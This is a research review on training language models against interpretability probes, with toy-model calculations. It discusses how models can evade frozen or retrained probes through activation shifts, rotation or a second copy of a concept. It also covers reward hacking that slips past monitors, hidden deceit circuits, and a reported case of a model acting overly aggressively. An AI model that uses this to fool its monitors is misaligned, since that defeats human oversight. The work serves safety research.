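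Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that the available reinforcement-learning versions of several larger models had almost the same activations as the originals, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 for every prompt. Because this change was too small to study, Tsatsos turned to models that developers had fine-tuned on instructions or on a stronger model's reasoning (distillation). In these models, the direction separating unsafe from safe requests rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. A probe fitted to the original model still worked about as well on the fine-tuned versions, with changes in AUC between −0.011 and +0.027.

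The old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation between the classes in the distilled models, more than the 82 to 86% expected from rotation alone. Tsatsos suggests that the direction turned partly into dimensions along which the prompts hardly vary, and a probe gives those little weight. Under distillation, 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts, so the safety direction seems to have moved along with everything else.

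Information can become harder to read even when no reward depends on it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed a 7-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on a coding reward. They used linear probes to read which task the prompt had assigned to a given name. Accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 for a probe fitted once and then frozen, but only to 0.792 for a probe refitted during training. Roughly half of the frozen probe's drop in accuracy therefore came from a change in how the model encoded the information, and a linear probe could no longer recover the rest.

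The effect on a concept seems to depend on the type of training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, shrinks the distance between a concept's class averages, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards preserves it. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) finds that the direction for refusing requests drifted during ordinary instruction tuning in all three models tested, with the most drift near the start.

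Training can also change a model's answers drastically while the encoding stays readable in the same place. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to judge whether a statement follows from a set of rules. The reward gave credit for the answer "derivable" even without a proof. When that credit was too large, the model called most underivable statements derivable. A probe fitted before training still separated derivable from underivable statements, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. The reward also gave separate credit for valid proofs, so the model may still have needed the distinction.

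### A penalty that passes through the probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz put a toxicity probe into the loss. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training because the instruction-tuned version rarely writes anything toxic. For each probe, the model responded to 500 toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier labelled the responses as toxic or not. Each probe was a logistic regression on the layer 20 activations, averaged over the words of a response.

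They then fine-tuned the model for one pass through 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might who wants the information in unfiltered text without the tone. The loss was

L = −log p_θ(x) + λ · p_probe(**h**).

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the comment *x*. In the second, p_probe is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to **h**, the average activation over all tokens in the batch. Wehner and Fritz set λ to 1 and kept the probe's weights fixed. In the runs with ten probes, they used each in turn.

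After training, they tested the probes in the loss, two held-out probes that had played no part in it, and two new probes fitted to the trained model. Perplexity on Wikipedia text serves as a check on general ability:

| Penalty | Toxic responses | AUC, probes in the loss | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes | Perplexity, toxic comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
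| None | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 33.3 | 34.2 |
| One probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| Ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 | 33.6 | 34.0 |

The probes in the loss became slightly less accurate, and retraining them restored their accuracy. The penalty had very little effect on behaviour. Fine-tuning raised the share of toxic responses from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. That difference is three responses out of 100 in a single training run, and a rate near 35% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points. Making the penalty much stronger didn't clearly help. With ten probes in rotation, toxicity was 37%, 36%, 32% and 34% at λ = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

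The form of the penalty may explain why it had so little effect. Because the probe reads the average over the batch, its gradient pushes every token's activation by the same amount in the same direction. This lowers the scores of toxic and harmless text alike and needn't change their order, which is all that AUC measures. Wehner and Fritz also suspect that the scores fell while their order stayed mostly the same, in which case a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy. The gradient also shrinks as the probe's probability p approaches zero, since the slope of the logistic function is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.01.

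If the old probe becomes less accurate after training but a new probe is accurate, the network may have had a second copy of the concept, but a single encoding that changed direction slightly would produce the same results.

The held-out probes don't establish that toxicity has more than one encoding. Wehner and Fritz compared the weights of ten probes, each trained on its own 500 responses, and found an average cosine of only 0.25. The probes therefore look like readings of different encodings, but a single encoding could produce the same result. Suppose toxicity lies along a single direction **u**, and each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with **u** because the rest of its weights fit noise specific to its sample. If the noise is unrelated across samples, two probes have a cosine of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A held-out probe that still works after training may therefore be reading the same encoding as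 the probe in the loss.

A stronger penalty in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) produced much larger effects. The experiments used two chat models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which never had safeguards, and a version of Llama 3 8B without its refusals. A linear probe at one layer gave each token of the model's answer a score *z*, positive for harmful text, and the penalty on that token was

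max(0, 1 + *z*),

which reaches zero once *z* is −1 or less. A second term kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original ones.

With frozen probes, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept giving harmful answers. They scored above 0.4 on StrongREJECT, which rates harmful compliance from 0 to 1. The activations had only shifted. Suppose harmful answers start with a probe score of 2 and harmless ones with −2. Adding one constant vector to every activation can lower all scores by 3, to −1 and −5. The penalty is now zero, but the two kinds of answer are still 4 points apart. New linear probes reached an AUC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

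This is good evidence that a readout can fail without a second copy of the concept. A shift along the probe's direction is enough, so the encoding doesn't have to rotate. Capability entanglement offers little protection against this, because a constant shift keeps all the information that later layers use to tell harmful text from harmless text.

Refitting the probes after each update prevents this, because the threshold moves with the shift. With refitting, training substantially reduced harmful answers on both models while benchmark scores stayed close to the original. The same method made Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, more honest. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer and to 0.75 with several.

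By the end of the harmfulness runs, the refitted probes had turned by up to about 90 degrees from their original directions. This rotation alone can't show whether the network switched from one copy of the concept to another or kept turning a single encoding away from the latest probe. The size of the rotation is also hard to judge, because the only comparison is with the frozen probe, which can't turn. Refitting probes to a model trained without the penalty would show how much they turn anyway.

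New linear probes could still read both concepts after this training, with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty. These tests used a fixed set of labelled answers, so they measure whether the model distinguishes harmful text that it reads, not whether it would write such text. One example suggests that the penalty changed what the model wrote without removing its ability to recognise harm, which matches Fel and colleagues' distinction between relying on a concept and expressing it. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama gave a recipe for a "bomb" dish. In a similar harmless recipe, a new probe scored the word "bomb" highest.

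The gain in safety is hard to interpret, however, because a model that produces gibberish scores well on harmlessness whatever has happened to its concepts. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the selected models' answers to harmful requests, and many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The honesty runs are more convincing because the answers stayed coherent.

In *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers fine-tuned models on data that encourages traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and compared two ways of keeping the trait out. In some runs, they penalised changes in the activations' projection onto the trait's direction. In others, they steered the model towards the trait during training only. Steering supplies the trait from outside, so training on the data no longer pushes the weights to produce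 it. The penalty held the projection down but did less than steering to keep the trait out of the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues suspected that the penalised models had come to represent the trait along other directions, which could mean that training had either added a second copy of the representation or moved the original.

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, the interpretability company behind *Features as Rewards*, similarly predicts that if a concept's direction is removed from the gradient but the training data require the concept, the model will eventually find another way to express it. The essay gives no measurements for this, but it explains the company's principle of "not fighting backprop", since blocking some of the ways a model can learn what the data teach leaves the others open.

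### Scores that choose between texts

A probe's score can also influence a model's output without a gradient through the probe. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, did this without training the language model at all. They put their probe inside a reward model, a separate network that scores answers, and subtracted the sycophancy score S from the ordinary reward R:

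R′ = R − λS.

They set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the reward across answers. A language model then wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and they kept the one with the highest score. To measure sycophancy, they compared how often the comments became more positive when the user claimed to like the poem versus dislike it. Choosing from more comments widened this gap under the ordinary reward and narrowed it under R′. So a probe can pick out less sycophantic text, but because no weights changed, the experiment can't show what training against a probe does to an encoding.

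Wehner and Fritz took the next step and trained on the probe's choices. Gemma-3-1B wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and the probe selected the least toxic, y⁺, and the most toxic, y⁻. They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

−log σ( β log[π_θ(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π_θ(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] ).

Here π_θ and π₀ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to a response, σ is the logistic function, and β was 0.1. The loss falls when training makes y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was in the original model. For comparison, they also built pairs with the text classifier, without any probe:

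| Pairs ranked by | Toxic responses | AUC, probes used for ranking | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes | Perplexity, toxic comments | Perplexity, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 | 41.8 | 37.2 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 | 41.4 | 37.0 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 41.4 | 36.9 |

All three versions lowered the rate of toxic responses, which started at 23%. Surprisingly, training on the probes' choices damaged probes less than training on the classifier's choices did. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training rewards a model for keeping whatever distinguishes the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

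A simpler explanation for why the ranking probes survived is that they scored the responses before training began, using activations from the original model, which was in effect already a frozen copy. The loss did not depend on those probes' outputs on the trained model, so training did not reward changing them.

That doesn't explain the drop to 0.770 for the classifier's pairs, but I would not be quick to call it a lost concept.

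The retrained probes did worse than the held-out ones, which had never seen the trained model's activations. If the encoding had only moved, the retrained probes should have done better. They may have had too few toxic responses to learn from, since only about one in nine responses was still toxic.

The labels may have contributed too. The text classifier that ranked the pairs also labelled responses as toxic or non-toxic when Wehner and Fritz tested the probes. Training against it could have removed the responses it rated as clearly toxic and left borderline ones, which are hard for any probe to classify. Testing every trained model on the same fixed set of texts would distinguish this effect from a real change in the encoding. With one run per condition, even the ordering of the three rows is uncertain.

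### Rewards from a frozen copy

Prasad and colleagues deliberately used a frozen copy when they rewarded a model for retracting or correcting its false claims. The reward multiplied the probe's score by the original model's ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic.

According to Prasad and colleagues' account of the work for Goodfire, freezing means the model learns to write text that scores well rather than to produce activations that fool the probes.

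The headline reduction of 58% in hallucinations combines several effects:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place.
- 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made later false claims less likely.
- 13 points came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

Much of the total reduction doesn't depend on training. The original model, with the same monitoring and inserted corrections, achieved a reduction comparable to the 31% that the trained model reached when its corrections stayed outside the answer. Only the first 10 percentage points measure training's effect on the model's unaided answers.

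After 360 training steps, Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on the trained model's own activations and used them to choose the best of 32 corrections. The success rates were essentially the same as when the probes ran on the frozen copy. The monitoring probes still worked on the trained model. Depending on whether the corrections went into the answer, these probes flagged 56 to 61% of the false claims, and 85 to 88% of the claims they flagged were false.

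So the encoding of these concepts stayed where the probes could read it. This is encouraging, because ordinary drift could have broken the probes even without any pressure on them. But it doesn't show that the encoding would withstand such pressure, which the frozen copy had removed. The transfer test also used a single run, and the model may not have changed much internally, since its unaided answers changed so little.

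Even with freezing, the model can learn to write text that the probes overrate, and its text may become less like the probes' training examples as training continues. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that further optimisation might make evading the probes easier than learning the behaviour. A parallel run in which the probes read the trained model's own activations would show how much of the stability comes from freezing. In other work, the results of training on a model's own readouts have varied with the probe, the training algorithm and how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

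## How easily could reward pressure produce a second, separable copy?

A frozen probe can fail because activations shift or an encoding rotates, so the training results so far can be explained without a second copy. A second copy could still form if the network can keep its other abilities without the first encoding, and if gradient descent can produce one from the network's starting weights.

### The entanglement argument

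Capability entanglement is the main reason to expect a readout to stay accurate under reward pressure. The argument has four premises:

- The network uses the concept for tasks other than the behaviour that the reward discourages.
- Those tasks depend on the same encoding that the readout reads.
- Training continues to reward those tasks.
- Any change that makes the readout wrong costs more on those tasks than it gains in reward.

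If all four are true, distorting the encoding raises the total loss, and gradient descent reverses the distortion.

Some evidence suggests that networks use alarming concepts for good purposes. *The Story So Far*, an Astral Codex Ten essay, describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview. Latents for security risks and unsafe code were active when the model took overly aggressive actions on its own computer. Blocking them made the model more aggressive, apparently because they also helped it reject risky actions.

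The developer determines whether training continues to reward the other tasks. A reinforcement-learning run on coding problems may never require the model to recognise a threat, in which case nothing in the run maintains that ability.

Duplication would break the second premise. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that human brains already use something like a readout as a reward, since people feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. A commenter suggests that this works because an accurate model of other people's feelings is useful in many other ways. Byrnes replies that usefulness protects the model of feelings but not its connection to the reward. If the brain routed around the readout, the accurate model would still exist, but the readout wouldn't detect it.

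Byrnes gives the example of some autistic adults who avoid eye contact and other triggers of overwhelming innate reactions. They may have no snap reaction to someone's anger but still understand perfectly well that the person is angry. This account of autism is speculative, but it illustrates what the reply requires: two ways of registering the same fact, where the second can keep working when the first stops.

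Even without a second copy of a concept, a constant shift in the activations can make a frozen probe wrong without harming any other task. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* also cites a finding by Bailey and colleagues that models can learn to disguise their activations from defences that read them. A concept's usefulness to the network therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will keep detecting it. That also depends on how far the network can disguise the concept without damaging its own computations, and on how strongly training favours the behaviour that the probe penalises.

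### Three ways around a readout

| Route | What training has to change |
|---|---|
| Use an existing duplicate | The later weights that read it |
| Rotate the encoding | The weights that write it and the later weights that read it |
| Build a new copy | The weights that compute the concept, write it and read it |

Reward pressure has to change a model least when the model already has a duplicate of the concept, even an imperfect one. *The Story So Far* suggests that a model penalised for one encoding of "cat", such as cats in biology, could rely on cats as a metaphor with only a limited loss of accuracy. A developer who penalises each substitute in turn also damages neighbouring concepts. The essay's guess is that a model that has lost 90% of its ability to think about cats will probably be useless for anything else. This entanglement makes a concept hard to remove as well as hard to distort.

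*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* treats rotating the encoding as the easiest way for gradient descent to lower a probe's score, but how much signal later neurons lose depends on how well the probe lines up with the encoding. If the encoding turns by an angle φ, a later neuron that still reads the old direction receives cos φ of the signal, which is 87% at 30 degrees and nothing at 90. A probe exactly along the encoding loses its signal at the same rate, so a rotation that silences the probe also cuts off the signal to every later neuron that hasn't adjusted.

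A badly aligned probe is much easier to evade. If the probe has a cosine of only 0.5 with the encoding, the two start 60 degrees apart. Turning the encoding another 30 degrees away brings the probe's score to zero, while the network's own neurons still receive 87% of the signal.

If an earlier layer has already computed the concept, the network can build a new copy by writing it along another direction, which takes much less work than computing the concept again from the input.

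These routes are hard to tell apart afterwards. Goodfire predicts that if a developer keeps removing a concept's direction from the gradient, the model will develop a new way to express that concept, and any of these routes could produce this result.

### A toy model of the second copy

The following model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A network has to output 1 for a toxic comment. It has a penalised encoding of strength a₁, which the output reads with a fixed weight of 1, and a second encoding of strength a₂, which the output reads with weight v₂. The task needs a₁ + a₂v₂ = 1, and the readout adds a penalty on a₁, so the loss is

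(a₁ + a₂v₂ − 1)² + λa₁².

When λ = 1 and there is no second encoding, the loss is lowest at a₁ = ½, where the output is only half of what the task requires. With the second encoding, setting a₁ = 0 and a₂v₂ = 1 reduces the loss to zero.

Assume that a₁ adjusts at once to its best value, (1 − a₂v₂)/2, and let a₂ = v₂ = s. The gradient of the loss with respect to a₂ is then

2(a₁ + s² − 1) · s = −s(1 − s²).

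Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, s therefore changes at the rate

ds/dt = s(1 − s²).

The time needed to grow from s₀ to s₁ is

½ ln[ s₁²/(1 − s₁²) ] − ½ ln[ s₀²/(1 − s₀²) ].

The next table gives the time until the second encoding contributes 0.81 of the required signal, which corresponds to s = 0.9. By then a₁ has fallen below 0.1. One row starts with an encoding that exists but that the output doesn't yet read:

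| Starting values | Time |
|---|---|
| a₂ = v₂ = 0.5 | 1.3 |
| a₂ = 0.5, v₂ = 0 | 2.0 |
| a₂ = v₂ = 0.01 | 5.3 |
| a₂ = v₂ = 0 | never |

A copy that starts at exactly zero never grows, because the gradient of each weight contains the other weight as a factor. This balance is as artificial as the one that keeps identical neurons identical when they receive equal gradients. Trained networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, and a tiny starting value is enough for the copy to grow. Making that value ten times smaller delays the growth by only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 units of time. A stronger penalty also makes little difference, because it multiplies the growth rate by 2λ/(1 + λ), which never exceeds 2.

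The same equations describe a rotation if a₁ and a₂ are two coordinates of one vector. To tell a rotation from a second copy, a researcher would have to look at how the network computes the two parts, because a shared earlier computation can make both fail the training test.

The toy model also assumes that the network has already computed the concept. Suppose instead that the network has to compute part of the concept again, so the second encoding needs three weights in a row, each equal to s. The growth rate becomes s²(1 − s³). Starting from 0.5, s still reaches 0.9 in about 1.4 units of time, but from 0.01 it takes about 100. The extra depth therefore greatly delays a duplicate that the network has to build, but has little effect on one that already works.

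### More readers and less freedom

Real concepts have many readers, meaning later neurons that use them. Suppose that N readers each need the full signal and that each has to grow its own weight on the second encoding. While the copy is small, it grows at the rate

2λ√N / (N + λ).

With λ = 1, the rate is 1 for one reader, 0.57 for ten and 0.20 for a hundred, so more readers slow the copy down but don't stop it. Raising the penalty can offset this slowdown. With a hundred readers and λ = 100, the rate is 10.

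The result is very different if most readers can't switch. If only one of ten readers can use the second encoding and λ = 1, the second encoding stops growing when it contributes 0.1, and a₁ stays at 0.9. The entanglement argument is most convincing in this case, but it requires that nine of the ten readers can't learn to use the copy, which is a much stronger condition than all ten using the concept.

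Limits on weight changes also favour existing duplicates. If training adds a pull of −(s − s₀) towards the starting value s₀, the equation becomes ds/dt = s₀ − s³. A copy starting at 0.5 settles at 0.79 and contributes 0.63, while one starting at 0.01 settles at 0.22 and contributes less than 0.05. Limited capacity would have a similar effect, because a new copy takes space from other features.

Reinforcement learning usually limits the change in the model's output probabilities instead, using a KL penalty. In the toy model, this penalty doesn't prevent the network from exchanging a₁ for a₂v₂, because the exchange doesn't change its output.

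### Rewards that don't pass through the readout

The toy model differentiates through the readout, whereas most reinforcement learning does not. A policy-gradient method samples a text *y*, gives it a reward R(*y*), and follows

∇E[R] = E[ R(*y*) · ∇ log π(*y*) ],

where π(*y*) is the probability that the model writes *y*. The probe's score changes only R, which the method treats as a fixed number. *the most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a literature review named after a common label for training on a model's internals, takes this point from *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026), where training against a deception probe sometimes left models honest and sometimes led to evasion.

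In the toy model, π depends on the weights only through the sum a₁ + a₂v₂. Exchanging one encoding for the other while keeping this sum fixed leaves every text's probability the same. The policy gradient along that exchange is therefore zero, however large the penalty, so there is no direct pressure towards a second copy.

Indirect pressure remains, because some texts score better than others. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* argues that this pressure is mostly benign at first. Suppose a model writes 32 answers and an accurate probe flags 16 of them for reward hacking. Nearly all of the other 16 are unflagged because the model didn't hack, so training mainly reinforces honest answers.

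That argument is persuasive for the first few updates but weaker later. Suppose that of 100 answers, 50 are honest, 49 are hacks that the probe catches and one is a hack that it misses. Once training has eliminated the 49, the only hack left is the one that the probe misses. If hacks earn more task reward than honest answers, and each round multiplies the ratio of missed hacks to honest answers by 1.5, that ratio grows from 1:50 to about 58:50 in ten rounds, so missed hacks are over half of all answers. If honest answers earn at least as much, as they might on an easier task, missed hacks don't become the majority.

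The probe might miss a hack simply because it scores the wording too low, which doesn't require a second encoding. But if the model already encodes hacking in two ways in different contexts, selection can favour texts that activate only the encoding the probe doesn't read.

### Updating desires but not beliefs

Byrnes agrees that training an ordinary language model against an interpretability tool is almost certainly a bad idea, unless the tool becomes so good that problematic thoughts can't escape detection. Byrnes is defending a different design, modelled on the brain, in which beliefs and desires are separate and learn in different ways. In Byrnes's simplified picture, desires are a learned linear function that scores thoughts or plans from the belief system. The interpretability readout is taken from beliefs, and its output changes the reward. The reward updates desires, while prediction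 errors update beliefs.

The reward therefore sends no gradient to the beliefs that the readout measures. Byrnes argues that this holds for any readout, from a linear probe to a team of researchers who study the activations for a week.

In the toy model's terms, the reward can change how much later parts rely on each encoding, but not a₁ or a₂. If a₂ is zero, changing v₂ has no effect on the output, so the reward creates no pressure to change it. A trace of a second encoding was enough in the toy model, but here the reward can't strengthen that trace; only prediction can.

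The separation is much better at preventing new copies than at preventing the use of encodings that are already strong, and Byrnes added a caveat to this effect on 13 February 2026. The belief system might already contain one deceptive plan that triggers the probe and another that doesn't. The reward wouldn't create the second plan, but if the system happened to try it, the reward would make the system more likely to use it again. A partly evasive plan might also earn some reward and lead gradually to a fully evasive one.

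Byrnes considers the separation a large difference between brains and language models. In a transformer, the same weights help represent what is true and choose what to write. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* ranks Byrnes's design as safer than a frozen-copy reward, a reward computed from the current model, or a penalty differentiated through the probe, but predicts that it will be hard to apply to language models.

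### Reusing deceit or rebuilding it

Dearnaley (2023) argues in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* that if imperfect rewards favour deceit during later training, reusing the parts of a language model that already produce deceit is much easier than learning them again. Language models are pretrained on millions of examples of human deceit and can imitate it when a prompt calls for it. Deceit is complicated to learn from scratch because a liar has to invent something plausible, keep the story consistent and remember what is actually true.

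Dearnaley therefore proposes locating those parts before the later training begins and checking them in frequent snapshots. If they become more active when they should be falling out of use, the developer should abandon the run and start again from the beginning. Dearnaley warns against using the finding to edit or retrain the model, because that might teach it forms of deceit that are harder to recognise.

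The toy model supports the claim about reuse. With three weights in a row, an existing copy takes over in 1.4 units of time, while a trace takes about 100. Real deceit presumably needs far more than three weights in a row.

Dearnaley also considers a model that has learned about the monitoring and acts to evade it. It would have to copy the deceit circuitry to another location, then restore the original circuitry to the state it would have had in an honest model, all between two snapshots and without access to its earlier weights. Dearnaley considers this somewhere between extremely hard and impossible.

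That estimate doesn't carry over to a penalty on a readout. Gradient descent can strengthen another encoding a little at each step, without any planning by the model. The original encoding also doesn't have to be restored, because the penalty rewards a low score on it. Dearnaley also expects quite a lot of components to correlate with deceit, because human deceit is so common and varied. If a readout covers only some of them, the rest are existing substitutes, the kind that takes over fastest.

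Dearnaley thinks that deceit rebuilt from scratch would be easier to catch, because it would develop slowly and work badly at first. But slow growth can also hide a copy. In the two-weight toy model, a copy that starts at s = 0.01 spends 2.3 of its 5.3 units of time below s = 0.1, where it supplies less than 1% of the signal and a snapshot could easily miss it.

### When another behaviour is easier than evasion

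In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda argues for finding out by experiment. He points out that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat internal measures differently. Gradient descent generally finds the easiest solution. The readout therefore has to be very robust if the model can do well only by breaking it, but if the model can also do well by behaving as the developer intended, the readout only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn.

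The toy model leaves out this alternative, because its task always demands the full signal. Giving the task error a weight of κ lets the network give up some of the signal:

κ(a₁ + a₂v₂ − 1)² + a₁².

With κ = 0.1 and no second encoding, a₁ settles at 0.09, so the network mostly stops expressing the concept. A second copy still grows, but at 0.18 times the original rate, so the time from s = 0.01 to s = 0.9 rises from 5.3 to about 29. A developer might well finish training before then. The calculation supports Neel Nanda's distinction, but it also suggests that a small remaining benefit still creates some pressure towards a copy.

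Neel Nanda is more worried about probes that developers retrain regularly than about frozen ones. Training against one frozen probe might leave the concept readable to a new probe, but repeated retraining penalises whatever the latest probe can read and could eventually make the concept hard to probe at all. In the toy model, a retrained probe could start reading a₂ as soon as the network relied on it, so an ordinary second copy would no longer help the network evade the probe, though a representation that is harder to read might. In the retrained-probe experiments on harmfulness and dishonesty, new linear probes still worked, but a longer run could end differently.

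Commenters on the essay raise two objections. One is a guess that reinforcement learning is worse than differentiating through a probe, because it may teach evasion that works against many probes instead of one. The policy-gradient argument doesn't settle this, since it concerns how evasion arises and not how widely it generalises. The other objection, about held-out tests, is that if training acts on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, a developer has to consider that the internals may have become misleading.

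Neel Nanda argues that a model's internals contain many kinds of evidence, so a non-linear probe may work where a linear one fails. Reward models, which developers have long used in training, are also in effect linear probes on a network's final layer. This precedent is only mildly reassuring, because a reward model is normally a separate network from the one being trained.

### Reserving a place for a concept

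A developer could try to decide before training where a model will encode a concept, instead of looking for every encoding afterwards. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) tested this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, using small autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. They scaled each compressed vector **z** to length 1 and reserved the first coordinate for red.

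Their loss adds three kinds of term to the reconstruction error. A separation term spreads the vectors out by penalising pairs that point in nearly the same direction. An anchor term pulls examples labelled "red" towards a chosen unit vector **v**:

1 − **z** · **v**.

In the "isolated" version, repulsion terms also push all colours away from the reserved coordinate. These terms are strongest early in training, before the anchor brings red back. The anchor needed only about 83 labels among 96,064 training examples.

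They then tried two ways of removing red. Suppression subtracts the red component from **z** while the network runs. Ablation permanently zeroes the weights that write and read the reserved coordinate. The mean squared reconstruction error, which was zero to two decimals before either change, rose as follows:

| Colour | Anchor only, suppression | Anchor only, ablation | Isolated, suppression | Isolated, ablation |
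|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the anchor alone, ablation also destroyed cyan, the opposite of red, because the network had represented cyan on the negative side of the red coordinate. Adding repulsion fixed this. A network that replaced red with a random colour would have an average error of 1/3, so an error of 0.34 gives no sign of a working second copy.

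The reported result is more selective than a typical run's because Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks for each version and chose the most selective of those with the best trade-offs. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error. For ablation, it was 0.98 in the chosen isolated network but averaged 0.86 across runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

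The small network also makes a second copy unusually difficult. All information about the colour has to pass through four or five numbers, and if a vector of length 1 points exactly along the red coordinate, its other coordinates must be zero. In the toy model, a₁² + a₂² = 1, so a₁ = 1 forces a₂ to be zero. A language model's activations have to represent many things about a toxic comment at once, so they can't all lie along a toxicity direction. Anchoring toxicity would then still allow another encoding at the same layer, and later layers could add more.

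The training also never penalised red, so the experiment shows that a developer can choose where a concept goes when nothing opposes the choice. It does not show whether the concept would stay there once a reward acted on its readout. Researchers could test this with the same autoencoders by adding a penalty on the red coordinate, keeping the reconstruction loss, and checking whether red reappears elsewhere.

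### Choosing which weights the reward updates

Gradient routing restricts the weights instead of the activations. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply each gradient by a mask that depends on the training example:

change in weights = −η · mask(*x*) · gradient(*x*),

where η is the learning rate. A mask of zero prevents an example from changing a weight, and a fraction reduces its effect. They used this to confine capabilities to chosen parts of a network, remove capabilities by ablating those parts, and separate the modules responsible for different behaviours in a reinforcement learner. It worked even when they applied masks to only a limited part of the data.

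A commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests using gradient routing to create the missing separation in language models, so that rewards from a readout update only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter doesn't know whether such weights exist, or whether a model built to have them would perform as well as others.

A cruder version needs no such weights. If training on the reward updates only the layers after the one the readout examines, the readout gives any given text the same score as it would on a frozen copy of the model. Training can't rotate the first encoding or strengthen another one in the frozen layers, but it can still change the later layers so that they read an existing duplicate or compute the concept again.

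*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies gradient routing to reward hacking with a method called GRAFT. The model has two adapters, which are small sets of added weights. When a monitor detects a hack, the update goes to the adapter that the developer will later remove. Undetected hacks receive a high reward and update both adapters, so the remaining adapter could learn its own version of the behaviour.

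The paper's hope is that the removable adapter absorbs these updates. If it already has features for hacking, an undetected hack may strengthen them instead of creating new ones in the other adapter. The toy model shows how that could work. Let the two adapters have strengths s_F (removable) and s_R (remaining), and let both supply the same behaviour:

ds_F/dt = s_F(1 − s_F² − s_R²), ds_R/dt = s_R(1 − s_F² − s_R²).

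The two adapters' strengths grow at the same percentage rate, so their ratio never changes. If the removable adapter starts at 0.5 and the remaining one at 0.01, the remaining adapter ends up contributing 1/2,500 as much as the removable one. If they start equal, each ends up contributing half, and removing one leaves a working copy in the other. Absorption therefore depends on training the removable adapter on detected hacks before undetected ones become common.

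The evidence for absorption is still thin. Earlier work found suggestive signs of it when only some examples had labels, and Shilov and colleagues reported that gradient sizes differed between parts of the network. In exploratory experiments with toy environments, GRAFT's two adapters didn't show a strong difference of this kind. GRAFT can also fail to remove hacking.
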